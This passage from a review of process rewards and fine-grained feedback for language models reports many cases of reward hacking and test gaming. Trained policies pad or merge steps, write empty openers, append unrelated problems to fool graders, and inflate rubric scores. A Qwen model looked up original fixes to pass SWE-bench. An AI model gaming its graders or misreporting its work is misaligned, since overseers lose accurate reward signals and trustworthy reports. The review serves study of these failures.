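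Even choosing among many candidates tests a reward model somewhat, since a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that it overrates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model's choices became slightly worse as the pool grew, while the process reward model's did not. This is the best evidence that step grading resists gaming. The test was mild, however, because the solutions came from a model that had never trained against either reward model. Lightman and colleagues deliberately excluded such training from the study.

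Even so, the process reward model accepted some wrong solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted one way for Bob to return each colour, five in all, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received, so he can return that colour in two ways, and the right answer is 1/3. The false step looks plausible, and a reader would have to recount to notice the error.

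### Could outcome labels teach the same thing?

Step labels may be unnecessary in principle, because comparing the scores of solutions that share steps shows what each step is worth. Suppose a solution with opening A and ending C earns two points, and one with opening A and ending D earns one. Ending D must be worth one point less than ending C, even though nobody graded the endings separately.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is then at most a constant times

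H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it. Quadrupling the number of labelled solutions halves the limit on the error. If the number of steps doubles, keeping the same limit takes eight times as many labelled solutions, provided that C doesn't change.

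Learning from step labels also depends on C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels need more data by a factor that grows only moderately with the number of steps, and that any larger gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

The theorem assumes conditions that often don't hold for language models. In text, the "situation" normally includes every word so far, so two solutions rarely share a situation, and C can be enormous. The true reward function also has to be among those under consideration. Most importantly for gaming, the outcome label has to equal the sum of the true step rewards. A right answer reached by faulty reasoning breaks this condition, and so does a wrong answer that an evaluator has been persuaded to approve. The theorem gives the number of labels a developer needs when the labels are accurate, so its guarantee doesn't cover either case.

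In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also prove that a developer can safely reward each step by how much it changes the expected result, compared with what the policy would normally achieve from that point. Rewarding each step by the expected result itself can lead to a worse policy. In the ticket problem, padding the answer with a trivial step leaves the chance of success unchanged, so that step would earn almost no reward under the first method. This works only if the estimates of that chance are accurate.

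In practice, step labels still seem to help. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, used only outcome labels to train an eight-billion-parameter model whose score at every word predicts its final score. It scored 44.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step, if any. A high score requires accuracy on both faulty and correct solutions. A model trained with step labels scored 78.3, but it was nine times as large. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 56.5 for a model closer in size, with seven billion parameters, trained on the step labels in PRM800K. That model started from one specialised in mathematics, which may explain part of its lead.

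### High rewards for wrong answers

Finding errors in a fixed set of solutions is easier than grading a policy that adapts to the grades. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two publicly available families of process reward models, Skywork and Qwen, on both tasks. They first edited existing solutions or their questions and measured how much the score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed on average.

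| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded, same mathematics | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| False assumption inserted in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording left the score unchanged, as it should. The other edits should have lowered the score sharply, since each either made the reasoning wrong or removed information needed to assess it. Skywork mostly failed to detect the false assumptions, and Qwen gave almost the same scores when the question was missing. The paper is inconsistent about swapped questions. Its text describes Skywork as reliable and Qwen as largely insensitive to the swap, but these averages show a bigger drop for Qwen. The researchers also searched for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. This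 worked very well against a small Skywork model and much less well against the larger models.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy using only the process reward. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. According to the paper's abstract, the resulting rewards were above 0.9 and true accuracy was below 4 per cent. In the detailed results, the reward from Skywork rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

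The policy trained against Qwen wrote the same sentence every time, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen was trained to find the first wrong step, and the researchers used the minimum of its step scores as the reward. The sentence contains no mathematics, so it had no wrong step to lower that minimum. Ordinary training had produced the same kind of empty remark as in the ticket example.

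The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent, though this figure applies only to Skywork. The other 57 per cent survived rewording, but that doesn't mean the reasoning improved, because the policy solved almost none of the training problems correctly.

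Rewording had hardly changed Skywork's scores in the earlier test, although that test used a larger version of the model. A reward model can be insensitive to style in ordinary solutions and still overrate certain phrases that only a trained policy would use so often. Tests on fixed solutions can easily miss this weakness.

In this experiment, the process reward rose almost to its maximum without any improvement in the answers. However, such a small policy might have made little progress on AIME problems under any reward, so its low accuracy doesn't show how much a better reward would have helped.

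### Splitting steps, merging them and changing the subject

The ScalePRM study used a stronger policy, with seven billion parameters, and had more success. Rahman and colleagues generated their step labels automatically, by having a language model check each solution 16 times and taking the majority verdict on whether each step was correct. The labels matched the researchers' own on 89 per cent of 788 steps.

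One experiment compared three reward models. The first gave only a verdict on the whole solution, the second judged every step before giving a verdict, and the third also explained each judgement. The policy's reward was always just the final verdict, so the models differed in how closely they examined the solution but not in how detailed the reward was.

Without rules on the format of an answer, the policy gamed all three reward models in the same way. It attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward model approved the response because of the second problem. Accuracy fell almost to zero. The two reward models that judged reasoning steps failed sooner than the one that gave only a verdict. Reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps against the first two, compared with about 400 against the third. This is a rare direct comparison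 of step graders and answer graders under the same optimization pressure.

The researchers then allowed only one answer per response and nothing after it. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 33.5 per cent with the verdict-only reward model, barely higher at 34.0 per cent with the one that judged steps, and much higher at 41.1 per cent with the one that also explained its judgements. Checking final answers against the correct ones gave 38.0 per cent.

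New exploits appeared when step grades entered the reward directly. One formula combined the share of correct steps with the verdict:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. The faulty ticket solution has three correct steps out of four and a verdict of 0, so it earns 0.30. If the model splits the easy arithmetic until nine steps out of ten are correct, it earns 0.36 for the same wrong answer. The policy did this in practice. A problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on, with simple additions spread over several lines. This formula produced the lowest accuracy of the four that the researchers tried.

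Padding raises the reward by only 0.06, compared with 0.6 for a correct verdict, but the training algorithm can magnify this gain. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. If all the attempts fail, with half earning 0.30 and half 0.36, the padded ones receive +1 and the others −1, the same values that right and wrong answers would receive in an evenly split group. On problems that the policy can't solve, it therefore learns only to pad.

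Another formula had the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. The formula gave each correct step 1/K points and each incorrect one −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, then subtracted the average over all steps in all attempts. If that average is 0.25, a solution with four correct steps gains nothing, because each step earns exactly the average. The same work written as one step earns 1 and gains 0.75. The reward model tended to mark the opening of that single step as correct, so a later mistake in it could go unpunished.

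### Why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process rewards early in its work on R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, but gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an analysis of how research projects develop, DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires repeated retraining. For the first version of R1, the company instead used fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format.

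"Inevitably" is stronger than the other evidence supports, since a policy trained with ScalePRM's best reward models did better than one rewarded for correct answers. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes hacking of a reward model for helpfulness, so the problem isn't specific to grading steps. Still, in a broad survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing between solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where hacking can be severe.

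Intermediate steps have proved hard to judge in other work too. *PRO-Step* (2026) used step labels from a language model to train a process reward model for systems that search documents before answering. A stronger model labelled a sample of the same steps, and the two sets of labels matched closely on final answers (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and moderately on searches (0.52). Agreement was barely above chance (0.12) on reasoning steps, which were labelled by whether a thought added anything useful.

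### Bad grades or a bad imitation of them?

When a policy games a process reward model, the step grades may have been wrong, or the reward model may have learned the wrong thing from correct grades. Knowing where the grades came from helps to tell these apart. A language model supplied the grades for ScalePRM. Tiwari and colleagues don't say who or what labelled the training data for Skywork and Qwen. People probably did not supply Skywork's labels, because it predicts the chance of eventual success, which developers usually estimate by having software complete a solution many times.

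Human labels don't prevent gaming either. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a policy against a process reward model that had learned from PRM800K's human labels. The policy ended up earning high rewards for empty or nonsensical responses. A second reward model, trained without human labels, resisted gaming for longer, but the policy eventually learned to exploit it by writing one step and stopping.

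The researchers also kept PRM800K's solutions but replaced the human labels with automatic ones. The policy no longer gave empty responses, but it still gamed the reward by writing its whole solution as one long step. PRM800K presumably contains few empty solutions, which gives a reward model little basis for scoring them, but this can't fully explain the earlier empty responses because both sets of labels covered the same solutions.

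A careful person would not approve a blank page as a solution to a mathematics problem. In these exploits the trained reward diverges from human judgement, so they are weak evidence about whether people's own step grades are easy to manipulate. The two large human studies don't settle that question either, because annotators in the DeepMind study had a reference solution and OpenAI's labellers knew the correct final answer. Neither group was like a hurried evaluator deciding whether a persuasive argument is true. The "convincing" solutions in PRM800K were chosen because a reward model scored them highly, not because they had persuaded people.

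Some evidence suggests that models could still game human step grades. PRM800K's instructions distinguish a positive step, which moves the solution forward, from a neutral one, which is only reasonable and correct. In the first phase of labelling, each solution continued from the suggested step the labeller had accepted, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. The labels recorded these steps as neutral, but Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, because this worked slightly better for choosing between them. Training a model on the same scores would therefore not have discouraged stalling.

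Grading actions one at a time removes one incentive to manipulate people, as Uesato and colleagues argue. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could gain by gradually steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user rates each action separately, a later change in those preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it. The argument doesn't apply to falsehoods that win immediate approval. For example, if a booking fails but the user can't see the error message, they would still approve a message saying that it succeeded.

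Step grades also apply only to what the model writes down. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, especially where a model might deceive. A model could therefore learn to write steps that graders like while reaching its answer some other way.

### Minimum scores, answer checks and fresh labels

Grading a solution by its lowest step score makes padding useless, because extra steps can't raise the minimum. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes training on the minimum for this reason. The rule for combining step scores matters less when choosing between finished solutions. In the PRM800K study, choosing by the minimum gave the right solution 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.2 per cent for the product of the step scores.

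Taking the minimum of the step rewards doesn't stop a policy from avoiding the work, as the Qwen experiment showed. In one version of the training in *Stop Summation*, the policy learned to write a single, extremely long step because the algorithm compared step rewards between solutions in a way that penalised those with more steps. Changing the comparison removed that bias, but another exploit produced responses with no steps.

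To discourage empty responses, the researchers added a reward for correct final answers. Training was sensitive to the balance between the two rewards, and it collapsed after 365 steps when they doubled the weight on process rewards. Rahman and colleagues got their best result, 44.0 per cent on the same three tests, by using a step's grade only if it agreed with the overall verdict. Correct steps in approved solutions earned a reward, incorrect steps in rejected solutions received a penalty, and all other steps received neither. This method still led to padding unless they penalised extra steps.

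Checking the answer helps most when software already has the correct answer to compare it with. For the street-tree question, an evaluator would have to judge the answer, and wrongly approving it would reward the steps that led to it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned graders by having a program check each step against a formal specification, but few steps in an ordinary written argument have one.

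Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns about exploits after they appear. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) shows the need for this, because the process reward kept rising during training while the task success rate peaked and then fell. The paper's method trains a new process reward model on each new policy's attempts, using labels derived from their outcomes.

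Evidence for retraining is mixed. Uesato and colleagues saw no significant benefit in early tests on models first trained to imitate human solutions. Lightman and colleagues retrained throughout their main project, but when they tried to measure the benefit in a smaller simulation, retraining was unstable and did not improve the reward models. Neither study trained a policy long enough against one reward model to produce exploits like the later ones. Fresh labels also help only if the labeller notices the exploit. Anyone would notice a blank response, but a tired annotator could miss the miscounted balls in Bob's bag in every round.

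## What does finer feedback cost, and can models supply it?

Developers pay for new labels each time a policy learns a new exploit, but finer labels don't always cost more. When researchers timed annotators on long answers, marking errors took little or no more time than choosing between answers, because they spent most of their time reading. Marking is relatively more expensive when outputs are short, when annotators need special training, or when someone has to look up every claim.

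Models can write critiques, mark errors and find judgements in users' comments for much less money. However, they invent some faults and miss others, and the people who check their work don't catch every mistake.

### Six minutes for either format

Wu and colleagues hired the same group of workers to give both fine-grained feedback and preferences on answers to factual questions. Workers spent about six minutes on each question in either format and earned an average of $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour. The researchers conclude that fine-grained feedback costs no more to collect than preferences.

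The two tasks each took six minutes but covered different amounts of text. For fine-grained feedback, a worker marked the errors in one answer, cited evidence and wrote a corrected version. For preferences, a worker compared four answers to the same question, which makes six pairs.

The comparisons produced 14,981 pairs after the researchers dropped ties, or one for roughly every 70 seconds of work. The marks and corrections produced about 15,400 labels on parts of sentences, 5,000 on whole sentences and 6,800 pairs of answers ranked by completeness. These counts don't show which format was cheaper, because a label on part of a sentence and a preference between two whole answers are not worth the same. It makes more sense to compare the models that each format produced for the same money. The model trained on marks made fewer factual errors, but its lead in overall preference could be due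 to chance.

Workers could also see a human-written answer, which made missing information easier to spot. Wu and colleagues say that annotators don't need one in practice, but spotting omissions would probably take longer without it.

### Ten pairs from one reading

CH-Wang and colleagues timed both formats on the same amount of text. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, about 9 per cent longer, when they also marked what they liked and disliked, with reasons.

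On average, annotators marked about ten spans per pair of answers and ticked about 40 boxes to explain them. If they did all the marking in the extra time, they marked one span every three and a half seconds. More likely, they marked spans as they read, or marking replaced some of the thinking that a bare choice requires. The spans averaged almost 80 words, so annotators were often highlighting whole passages rather than searching for the exact phrase at fault.

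An ordinary comparison produces one preference pair. With marking, the same two answers produce 10.4 pairs: the original choice, plus one edit for each of the 4.7 disliked spans in each answer. The time per pair is then

- 419 / 1 = 419 seconds for ordinary choices
- 455 / 10.4 ≈ 44 seconds with marking

This makes marking look more than nine times as efficient, but the extra pairs are less useful than independent ones because successive edits of an answer share a question, an annotator and most of their words. A model trained on 277 of the edits did almost as well as one trained on all 1,303.

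CH-Wang and colleagues warn against counting pairs. They point instead to the small gain over full rewrites for 9 per cent more annotation time. But the full rewrites also used the marks, so the relevant comparison is with the model trained on ordinary choices. A 169-point lead over that model is worth 36 seconds per comparison, even if the marks account for only part of the lead.

### Recording an error and finding it

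The overhead was small because reading and comparing the answers already took seven minutes. If an evaluator needs only 30 seconds to judge a short reply, 36 seconds of marking more than doubles the time. For a chatbot user who presses a thumbs-down button in two seconds, highlighting even one sentence is a lot of extra work.

Recording a fault is also much quicker than finding one. An annotator can highlight the invented survey in the street-tree answer in a few seconds, but may need several minutes to confirm that the survey doesn't exist. If annotators looked up ten claims at 30 seconds each, a comparison would take 719 seconds instead of 419, an increase of 72 per cent.

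An overhead of 36 seconds leaves almost no time for extra checking, which weakens the argument that people who must mark errors will check more claims. The annotators probably recorded objections they would have had anyway. Marking of this kind costs little, but it is unlikely to expose a falsehood that reads well. A developer who wants annotators to find such falsehoods has to pay for the time they spend checking.

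Written explanations seem to take little extra time for similar reasons. The experienced crowd workers in the study by Kutlu and colleagues needed almost no extra time to explain their ratings, and they only had to point to evidence in front of them.

### Lighter ways to mark a translation

The professional translators in the study by Freitag and colleagues had to classify every error they marked by type. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler method in which annotators mark each error as major or minor, without naming its type, and then score the whole passage out of 100.

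The median time per passage was 29 seconds with the simpler method and 38 seconds with full classification. Because individual speeds varied, the researchers also averaged each annotator's median, which gave 34 and 49 seconds. The specialists who classified errors also earned twice the hourly wage, so full classification cost between 2.6 and 2.9 times as much per passage. The researchers had no timings for plain scores, so the study doesn't show how much marking adds to their cost.

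The cheaper marks were just as good for ranking translation systems. Each method put 94.9 per cent of pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier expert evaluation.

The simpler method did worse at recording individual faults. To test attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators using the simpler method marked the nonsense 56 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those who classified errors. But the annotators using the simpler method scored the damaged passage below the original overall 86 per cent of the time, so they must have noticed faults they didn't mark. Training on the marks alone would lose that information, which is a reason to collect an overall score as well.

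The timings also depend on how thorough the annotators were. The specialists in this study marked 0.53 errors per passage, while those in the earlier evaluation marked 3.37 in the same translations. Finding about six times as many errors may well take more than 38 seconds.

### Noise or a difference of opinion?

Annotators seldom mark exactly the same words, so Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on whole sentences and parts of sentences, where agreement was much better. CH-Wang and colleagues prefer to explain the disagreement by supposing that people would accept many of each other's marks if asked, rather than by treating exact marks as mostly noise.

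There is evidence for the first reading. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators repeat their work after two months. Among those who classified errors, only 29 per cent of errors overlapped at all with one the same person had marked the other time, and only 8 per cent also matched in severity and detailed type. Disagreement between people can't explain this, because each annotator was compared with themselves.

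In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) at Google tested the second reading by asking professional translators to review passages with errors already marked. The reviewers could delete, change or add marks. The existing marks came from the same translator, another translator or a model, and the researchers did not tell the reviewers which. In one document per language pair, the researchers also planted false marks on words that none of three earlier translators had marked. The ranges in the table cover Chinese to English and English to German, and each figure is a percentage of the existing marks.

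| Source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept as they were | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10–11% | 6–8% | 81–83% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 21–25% | 12–13% | 62–67% | 55–59% |
| A model | 25–29% | 23–28% | 48% | 174–202% |
| Planted false marks | 71–82% | 4–5% | 13–25% | – |

Translators deleted at most about a quarter of each other's marks, which supports the idea that people would endorse much of what others mark. But they also left in place some marks that were almost certainly wrong (last row), which is a reason for caution. They deleted a tenth of their own marks, so some of the disagreement comes from mistakes in marking. They added far more marks than they deleted, even to their own work, so much of the disagreement comes from errors that someone missed the first time.

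A marked error is better training evidence than an unmarked sentence, because every fault the reviewer overlooks is labelled as good text. A second reviewer can catch some of these faults, but doubles the cost of review.

### Categories, unused labels and extra reward models

Someone also has to decide what annotators should look for. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people mark 100 answers and explain each mark in their own words, then sorted the explanations into their list of 39 reasons. A list made for one task may not suit another, and Wu and colleagues name this design work as a limitation of their method.

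Detailed instructions make recruitment harder too. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification test, chose 15 workers, and kept checking and commenting on their work. The workers sorted marked errors into five types, but the researchers merged these into two for training. They also left the workers' labels for the importance of each missing piece of information out of the completeness reward. Developers can save money by deciding how they will train on the labels before they ask for them.

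Using three reward models instead of one added only about 1 per cent to the training time in this case, although it took more memory. Choosing how much weight to give each one was more demanding, because every combination of weights requires a new training run. A run took about 15 hours on two high-end chips, so testing ten combinations would take about 150 hours, and larger models would need far more computing power.

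Developers can avoid some of these costs by inferring fine-grained rewards from coarse labels. Nikulkov trained reward models on ordinary choices between answers, with an added penalty of

Σₖ (rₖ − r)²

where rₖ is the score after the first k tokens and r is the score of the complete answer. The penalty pushes each partial score towards the final score that the model expects. A second penalty discourages large jumps from one token to the next. With both penalties, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 could read only the first half of two answers and pick the preferred one 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on complete answers hardly changed.

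In one example, an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, and the score fell sharply at that number even though no annotator had marked an error there. But such scores can only reflect what people preferred, so they could just as easily rise at the invented survey.

### Twelve attributes or one score

More detailed labels can even produce a worse reward model. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* with about 5,000 computer-generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 according to how well it suited a purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The coarse label was the average of these ratings.

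The fine-grained labels came from software. Google's PaLI model scored each image on eight qualities, including brightness, distortion and realism. Another system checked whether the image matched four aspects of the prompt, such as the objects and actions it mentioned. One reward model learned to predict people's ratings directly from the image and prompt. Others first predicted the attributes, then combined them in a weighted sum.

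The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images more accurately. It was also better on a fixed budget, assuming that every label costs the same, because each added attribute leaves money for fewer images. The difference was less clear when people compared images selected by the two kinds of reward model. They preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6 per cent of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9 per cent, and were unsure about the rest.

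Collins and colleagues suspected they had chosen the wrong attributes, so they built an artificial test in which they knew the right ones. They used fixed rules to label each image good or bad according to whether it was realistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on these three attributes now beat one trained on the overall label. Adding the other five attributes helped little, and using only those five gave much worse results.

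The first experiment doesn't show that detailed labels from people would fail, because a model, PaLI, supplied the attribute labels. PaLI may have judged the attributes differently from people, or a weighted sum may have been too simple a way to combine the labels. The labels also described whole images and didn't locate faults.

The first experiment scored reward models on how well they predicted people's overall ratings. When a confident tone misleads evaluators, the model that best predicts their ratings will reward that tone. A model restricted to accuracy, relevance and completeness might predict those ratings less well but still be safer to train against.

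The same study timed people as they compared images. Choosing an overall preference took 52.7 seconds on average. Answering separate questions about the eight qualities took 186 seconds in all, ranging from 12.8 seconds for which image was funnier to 56.1 seconds for which was more distorted. The total is three and a half times as long as the overall judgement, whereas marking long answers added 9 per cent. An image takes little time to view, so the questions have less work in common. Some of the questions were also nearly useless. For example, people were unsure which image was funnier in 98.6 per cent of cases.

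### Critiques from a model

OpenAI trained models called CriticGPT to point out faults in code that other models had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred these critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time when the code contained naturally occurring errors. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

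The critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that annotators had rated "flawless", most of them in tasks that didn't involve code. Fine-grained feedback is supposed to prevent false approvals like these. However, the count doesn't show how many errors the critics missed.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject correct code. Teams of a person and a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. This is a reason to keep a person involved, although it adds labor costs.

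OpenAI trained the critics with RLHF, so their training also rewards winning approval. An evaluator who can't tell whether a reported bug is real may reward a critique for sounding expert. People preferred the critiques 63 per cent of the time, but that doesn't prove the critiques were correct.

### Starting from a model's marks

A model can help annotators by marking likely errors for them to review. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, using the simpler method of marking translation errors. GPT-4 marked errors first, then professional translators corrected its marks and scored each passage.

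| Measure | Without the model's marks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Planted nonsense that annotators marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged passage scored below the original | 86% | 76% |

The time per error fell by more than half, but mainly because there were more errors on the page. GPT-4 had supplied 1.51 marks per passage before anyone started work. The time per passage, which determines the bill, fell by only 10 per cent. (The 71 seconds must come from a different way of averaging, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors is nearly 130.)

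Riley and colleagues found similarly small savings of 12 per cent for Chinese to English and 2 per cent for English to German. The models' marks did improve quality, in that translators who started from them agreed more closely with carefully reviewed human marks. People working from scratch in that study had found 2.7 times as many errors as the models. In the other study, GPT-4 had marked more errors than the annotators, which suggests that the value of a model's help depends on how thorough the people are.

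People who review a model's marks may accept false ones. Riley and colleagues planted false marks and found that translators kept 12.8 per cent of them unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8 per cent in English to German. The medians were lower, at 8.8 and 13.5 per cent, because a few people accepted far more than the rest, including one who kept 78.8 per cent. Developers could routinely plant false marks to identify such annotators. The planted marks had random positions and labels, though, and a model's own mistakes may look more plausible.

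People may also trust text that the model has left unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues tested this with planted nonsense that GPT-4's marks deliberately didn't cover. Annotators who saw GPT-4's marks marked the nonsense more often than those who worked without help, so they were still reading the unmarked text. After seeing the model miss something obvious, they also became slightly warier, and the share of its marks that they accepted fell from 84 to 73 per cent. But their overall scores reflected the damage less reliably than before. The nonsense consisted of random words, which are much easier to notice than a well-written falsehood.

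Zouhar and colleagues suggest saving almost a quarter of the budget by skipping passages in which the model finds no errors. Annotators added no marks to 88 per cent of those passages, and skipping them barely changed the ranking of translation systems. For training, the other 12 per cent could matter a great deal, because if people never check the outputs that the model marks as error-free, a policy can raise its reward by producing errors that the model misses.

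A model may also favour outputs from systems like itself. GPT-4 was one of the translation systems being tested, and it ranked first in both its own error marks and the assisted human scores. The researchers recommend using a different model to mark the errors.

### Judgements hidden in users' replies

Another way to cut costs is to use feedback that people give anyway. When programmers tell a coding assistant "no, revert it", they are judging its last piece of work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team collected such judgements from conversations between its senior engineers and a coding assistant.

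A Qwen model read the conversations and labelled each round, meaning one message from the engineer and the assistant's full response. It had to quote the words that supported each label, choose "neutral" when in doubt, and record separately whether the engineer's criticism was fair. This produced 535,737 labels from 125,528 conversations. Excluding the opening rounds, 76.6 per cent of the labels were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive, since satisfied people usually move on to the next request.

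The researchers then compared three ways of training on these conversations. A model trained to imitate everything the assistant had done solved 54.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. Giving slightly more weight to approved work and less to rejected work raised the score by one percentage point. The best method made approved work more likely and rejected work less likely, while still imitating neutral work, and raised the score to 59.8 per cent. On a company benchmark, the same method raised the score from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent.

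The Qwen team call these stretches "spans", but each one covers the assistant's whole response to a request, which can include many actions. The labels are therefore finer than one verdict on an entire conversation but coarser than a highlighted sentence. This coarseness may explain why ignoring rejected work altogether lowered the average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, since most of the steps in a rejected response may have been sound.

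The team also tried discarding whole conversations that had failed or that the engineer had abandoned, with no significant gain. This is some evidence that the finer labels help, but the best method also used a different kind of training. A fairer test would use that same kind of training with one verdict per conversation.

These labels take none of the engineers' time, but they depend on what the engineers noticed. If an engineer overlooks a bug and asks for the next feature, the model may label the faulty work as neutral or even approved. Training then imitates or rewards that work. Senior engineers can at least run the code, but someone who has just read the street-tree answer has no such test and might well thank the chatbot for the statistics even if they are wrong.

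Higher SWE-bench scores also need careful interpretation, because a model can pass the tests without solving the problem honestly. In a separate experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, 41 per cent of another Qwen model's attempts at SWE-bench Verified passed while using suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Penalising these shortcuts during training reduced the figure to 0.7 per cent.

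### How long should a checklist be?

A model can check an output against a rubric at little cost. The Qwen team used rubrics averaging 26 criteria per task to judge web pages that models had built for 671 tasks. The model judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons. The comparisons presumably allowed ties, since guessing between two options would give about 50 per cent agreement. As with error marks on translations, a method that ranks systems well can still be unreliable for judging single outputs.

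More detailed instructions helped only up to a point. In another experiment, a Qwen model judged complete software projects against a checklist it had written, and the researchers compared its judgements with the results of existing tests. They revised its instructions several times, telling it to run the code, to test the whole project and not to repair faults before judging them. Its success rate at picking the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9 to 67.4 per cent, but fell to 59.6 per cent when they added long lists of prohibited commands and further rules. The researchers think the extra rules overwhelmed the model.

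Ticking off criteria was not clearly better than giving an overall score either. With the most successful instructions, the judge's overall score correlated slightly more strongly with the test results (0.60) than the share of criteria passed did (0.56). With the three earlier versions of the instructions, the share of criteria passed had the stronger correlation.

Policies also learned to exploit rubrics. When a judge assessed web pages from their code and screenshots, the policy wrote longer and longer code, which raised its score. The Qwen team then built a judge that opened each page in a browser, clicked its buttons and filled in its forms before applying the checklist. Policies trained with this judge scored higher on test problems, and their code stayed about the same length.
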